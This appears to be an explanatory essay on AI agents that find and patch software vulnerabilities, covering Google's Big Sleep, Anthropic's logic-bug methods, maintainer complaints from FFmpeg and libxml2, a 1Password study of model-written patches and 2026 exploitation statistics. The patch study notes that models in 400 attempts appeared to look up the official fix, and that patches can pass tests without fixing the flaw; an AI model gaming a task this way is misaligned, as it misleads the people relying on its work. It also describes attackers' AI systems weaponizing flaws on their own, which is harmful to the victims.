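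The comparison has limits. Google was testing two of its own tools on its own software, although outsiders can look up many of the reports in Chrome's public bug tracker. V8 is also only one program, and an unusual one. Most importantly, the comparison leaves out cost. Groß considered it too early to compare the price per bug, since Google had put some work into making the fuzzing system efficient but had not done the same for Big Sleep. If the agent proved many times more expensive, finding as many bugs as the fuzzing system would be much less impressive.

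### Bugs that do not crash

Naptime accepted a crash as proof, and Big Sleep's reports on V8 still go through a system that sorts crashes. Relying on crashes works well for V8, where even a subtle error in how the engine analyzes code often corrupts memory. It is less suited to logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without crashing, for instance by letting the wrong user change a file.

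Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested four ways of using a model to find logic bugs. In the simplest, an agent reviews the code and reports what looks wrong. In another, which Faisal explains in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), the model tries to prove informally that the program is correct, and any step it can't prove points to a possible bug. The other two were fuzzing with checks written by the model, and symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead to each part of the program.

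The researchers tried these methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite and three other projects. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic's model Mythos 5. When the researchers told the model which rule the program had broken, the proofs found all 21 bugs, code review 20, symbolic execution 13 and fuzzing only one. Without that hint, code review found 11 and the proofs eight. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out the rule, a step that crash detection doesn't require.

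Newer models are better at this. Without hints, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the set is small, and newer models have memorized some of the old bugs from their training, which probably inflates their scores.

The new finds don't have that problem. The proof method found more than a hundred errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run inside it. In one case, the checker correctly treated a 64-bit memory address as non-zero but wrongly applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits. A non-zero address can still have 32 zeros in its lower half, so the checker approved programs that could read memory unsafely. Antipov reports that the error dated from 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. Anthropic also found a flaw in macOS that let any local user take full control of the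 computer by changing who owned system files, and Apple's newer hardware protections for memory did not prevent this.

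## Whether the discoveries mainly help defenders

Attackers could also use the methods that find flaws in V8, Linux and macOS. Google argues that these methods still favour defenders, because attackers cannot use a flaw that is fixed before release. Project Zero made this case when it announced the 2024 SQLite bug. Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, went further in *A summer of security*, writing that AI agents can give defenders "an edge like no other tool that came before them".

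### Before and after release

The case that these discoveries mainly help defenders is strong for unreleased code. The developer can have an agent review each change, then fix any flaws it finds before users get the new version. An attacker who finds the same flaw at the same time gains very little, because hardly anyone is running the faulty code yet. The 2024 SQLite bug, for example, was fixed before it reached an official release.

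The argument depends on the defender finding most of the flaws an attacker would find. In the V8 comparison, Big Sleep and the fuzzer Fuzzilli each found flaws that the other probably could not have found, so an attacker with a third tool might find flaws that both missed.

The benefit to defenders is less clear when the flawed code is already on people's machines. CVE-2024-9143 had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades when Google found it, and an attacker could have found it at any time before that. The discovery could protect users only after Google reported the flaw, OpenSSL's developers fixed it, the makers of other products adopted the new version, and their customers installed it. Until that last step, an attacker can still use such a flaw, and publishing the fix makes this easier because it shows roughly where the flaw was.

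Google accepts part of this. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but warns that the transition "creates a critical window of risk". deSouza runs Google's security products business, so he has a commercial interest in this warning, but it follows from the delays described above.

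### The SQLite flaw that attackers may have known

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found CVE-2025-6965, a memory-safety bug in SQLite that attackers seemed to have known about before defenders did. A query could contain more aggregate terms, such as sums and counts, than there were columns available, which could corrupt memory. Walker called it a critical flaw "known only to threat actors" and at risk of being exploited. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

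According to a Google spokesperson in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the clues had been.

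The flaw and its fix in SQLite 3.50.2 are public, so the bug was verifiably real, but nobody outside Google can confirm that attackers knew about it. It's also unclear how Google established that Big Sleep had found the attackers' flaw and not a different one nearby. Such a mix-up is plausible, because in 2024 the agent was searching for one SQLite bug and found another.

It is just as hard to judge how much of the work Big Sleep did, because that depends on how specific the clues were. If they pointed to one feature of SQLite, Big Sleep had a small area to search, and a human expert might have found the vulnerability in a day or two. The find was much more impressive if the clues pointed only to SQLite as a whole.

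Google may well be right about all of this, and it has good reason to keep the clues secret, since publishing them could show attackers how it watches them. Even so, Walker's statement that Google "cut it off beforehand" seems too strong. Many phones, browsers and other products carry their own copies of SQLite, and the fix protected them only after their makers updated those copies. An attacker with a working exploit could have kept using it against products that hadn't been updated.

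### FFmpeg and the cost of fixing

Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player all use the media library FFmpeg, and volunteers write nearly all of it. In 2025 Big Sleep reported a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format from the games company LucasArts. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game Rebel Assault II.

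FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw but objected to how it was handled. On X in October 2025, they called the finding "CVE slop" and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on people's hobby code and expect volunteers to fix what it found. PiunikaWeb (2025) quotes a blunter version of the complaint, which ended "just submit a patch".

Niedermayer (2025), an FFmpeg maintainer, wrote to the project's mailing list in August about a surge of new reports. FFmpeg had 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz, including 17 security vulnerabilities, and Big Sleep's "fully AI" generated reports were now arriving too. He said the continuous stream of security issues was "a factor" in the late release of FFmpeg 8.0. His message doesn't show that Big Sleep caused the delay, because the counts are for OSS-Fuzz and he didn't say how large a factor the reports were.

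Other volunteers had similar complaints. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a library for reading XML files, spent hours sorting through security reports without pay and objected to Project Zero "breathing down the necks of volunteers". He later stepped down, and TechSpot reports that the number of minor reports and the lack of pay were the deciding factors.

The Smush report wasn't slop in the usual sense of an invented or worthless report. An attacker doesn't need a victim who plays Rebel Assault II. Programs that accept video files often let FFmpeg work out the format, so whoever makes the file can choose which decoder runs. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), the public record of the flaw, describes a crafted animation that makes the decoder write to memory it has already freed. Checking whether a file is in this format is enough to trigger the flaw. The record also lists the affected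 versions as 7.1.1 up to 8.0, which suggests that the faulty code may be much newer than the game. FFmpeg has a stronger argument when it asks who should do the fixing.

Google doesn't seem to have answered FFmpeg directly, but its side has a fair case. Its reports describe real bugs and include a reproducer, which saves maintainers a lot of triage. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing vulnerability information serves the public. Others pointed out that attackers with similar AI tools would soon find the same flaws, so not looking for them would protect nobody. Google also pays for some of the work, since it runs OSS-Fuzz for free and has offered rewards for writing security fixes for open-source projects.

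The deadlines were standard too. A project has 90 days to fix a flaw before Google publishes the details, and if it meets the deadline, users get another 30 days to adopt the fix (Willis, of Project Zero, 2025). Since July 2025, Google has also been trying out an earlier notice, including for Big Sleep. Within a week of reporting a flaw, Google names the project and product and gives the deadline.

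The notice contains no technical details, although some coverage, including TechSpot's, makes it sound as if Google publishes the flaw itself after a week. Google wants the notice to alert companies whose products include the affected software, so that they are ready to adopt the fix. Volunteers may still feel pressured, because everyone can now see that they are working to a deadline.

Google has since moved towards FFmpeg's position. In October 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said it had begun submitting patches written by its agent CodeMender to important open-source libraries, and that maintainers had accepted many of them. OSS-Fuzz started attaching CodeMender patches to some of its reports in July 2026. Kilian and Ingram acknowledged that many AI-generated patches take maintainers more effort to review than they are worth. OSS-Fuzz therefore sends none to projects that restrict AI-written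 code, and any project can opt out. However, the announcement did not mention Big Sleep's reports, which were the ones FFmpeg had complained about.

Google has also had trouble with AI-generated reports. In October 2026 it suspended its open-source bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, after a "significant rise" in AI submissions, according to *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

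### How good the patches are

If models could write reliable patches, much of this dispute would disappear. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for the password-manager company 1Password in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They used six serious flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel and four other open-source programs. They chose flaws that had become public between March and May 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

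Two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made 6,480 attempts between them. The researchers varied the instructions and sometimes gave the models wrong information about the flaw, as a mistaken developer might. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

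| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but also changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%.

More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed user input to a component that could run it as code. A sound fix would replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often only neutralised certain characters in the input. This stops the known attack but might not stop others.

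These figures probably understate what models can do on ordinary bugs. The researchers picked flaws whose fixes touched several files, functions or paths through the code. The fixes for CVE-2024-9143 and the cJSON bug were shorter. 1Password reported criticism that the test's constraints may have held the models back, and both companies have since released stronger models. The two models also did most of the grading, though people reviewed cases where the models disagreed.

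A patch can stop the one input that crashed the program and pass every existing test without fixing the flaw. This test did not include CodeMender, but the results suggest that any automated patching system, including Google's, could have this weakness.

Patching already seems to lag well behind the discovery of flaws. In 2026 Anthropic ran Project Glasswing, a large effort to use its models to find software flaws, and published a ledger of 1,611 findings. Garrity (2026), in *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, counted only 27 released patches for them by 21 July. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic had not updated the ledger since launching it in May. But Anthropic also wrote that progress was now limited by "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch".

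### Attacks in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found more successful attacks, whereas one might hope to see fewer if AI discovery mainly helped defenders. Attackers exploited an average of about 10.5 different vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. New vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (figures reported in Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

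N-days account for roughly 60% of that growth. Zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, which leaves n-days rising from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and published descriptions of flaws. That would fit the weak point in Google's argument, which is the delay between releasing a fix and installing it. But this is only a possible explanation, and zero-days also jumped to 22 in August.

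Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that attackers were seen using only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

Google also found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own commands on someone else's computer. Google thought the difference was largely due to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems, where a flaw is more likely to be serious.

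An AI discovery meant for defence led to attacks within days of its disclosure. Hacktron AI, a research agent from outside Google, found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software that let attackers run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners, on the systems of customers who had not yet protected themselves. No one can know whether those customers would have been better off without the discovery, because attackers might have found the flaw on their own and used it for months. Google called such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

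In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. He compiled them from Anthropic's disclosures and a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% he reports for vulnerabilities generally. He concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. He thinks giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

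The two rates aren't quite comparable, though. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, divided by the number of flaws published in the same six months. The AI-found flaws are mostly recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. Other new flaws are a closer comparison. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, or about 0.6% of those published. On that comparison, AI-found flaws look somewhat riskier than average. But 14 cases is a very small sample, many of the AI-found flaws had been public for more than 31 days, and researchers probably chose important software to search.

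The two organisations also count differently. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in six months, while Google recorded 141 in eight months, so their figures can't be compared directly.

Neither dataset isolates the effect of AI. CVE entries have no standard label for flaws that AI found, so both organisations miss some. Evidence that attackers exploited a flaw rarely shows whether they used AI. Disclosures can also rise for other reasons, such as more people looking for flaws or more organisations issuing CVEs.

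The largest gap in the data concerns the benefit that Google emphasises most, which is fixing flaws before software is released. These flaws usually get no CVE and never appear in a count of attacks. Cloud companies also often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. Neither dataset can therefore show how many attacks AI has prevented this way.

### Attackers with the same abilities

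Attackers can also find vulnerabilities themselves. In May 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented this by discovering the plan. As with CVE-2025-6965, outsiders can't verify much of this account.

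In November 2026 Google reported that an AI system had by itself turned flaws into working attacks on real targets (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). State-backed hackers and criminal groups were both adopting systems of cooperating agents to speed up their intrusions. As a result, companies that used to have weeks to install an update, which is the slowest part of the process, may now have days.

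Defenders benefit most from finding flaws in unreleased code, but much of the code in a new release is old. In 2026, XBOW, which makes AI tools for security testing, produced an exploit for Chrome that used a flaw in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine. Big Sleep's daily review covers the newest changes, so it could miss an older flaw in V8, which could then still ship in every new version of Chrome.
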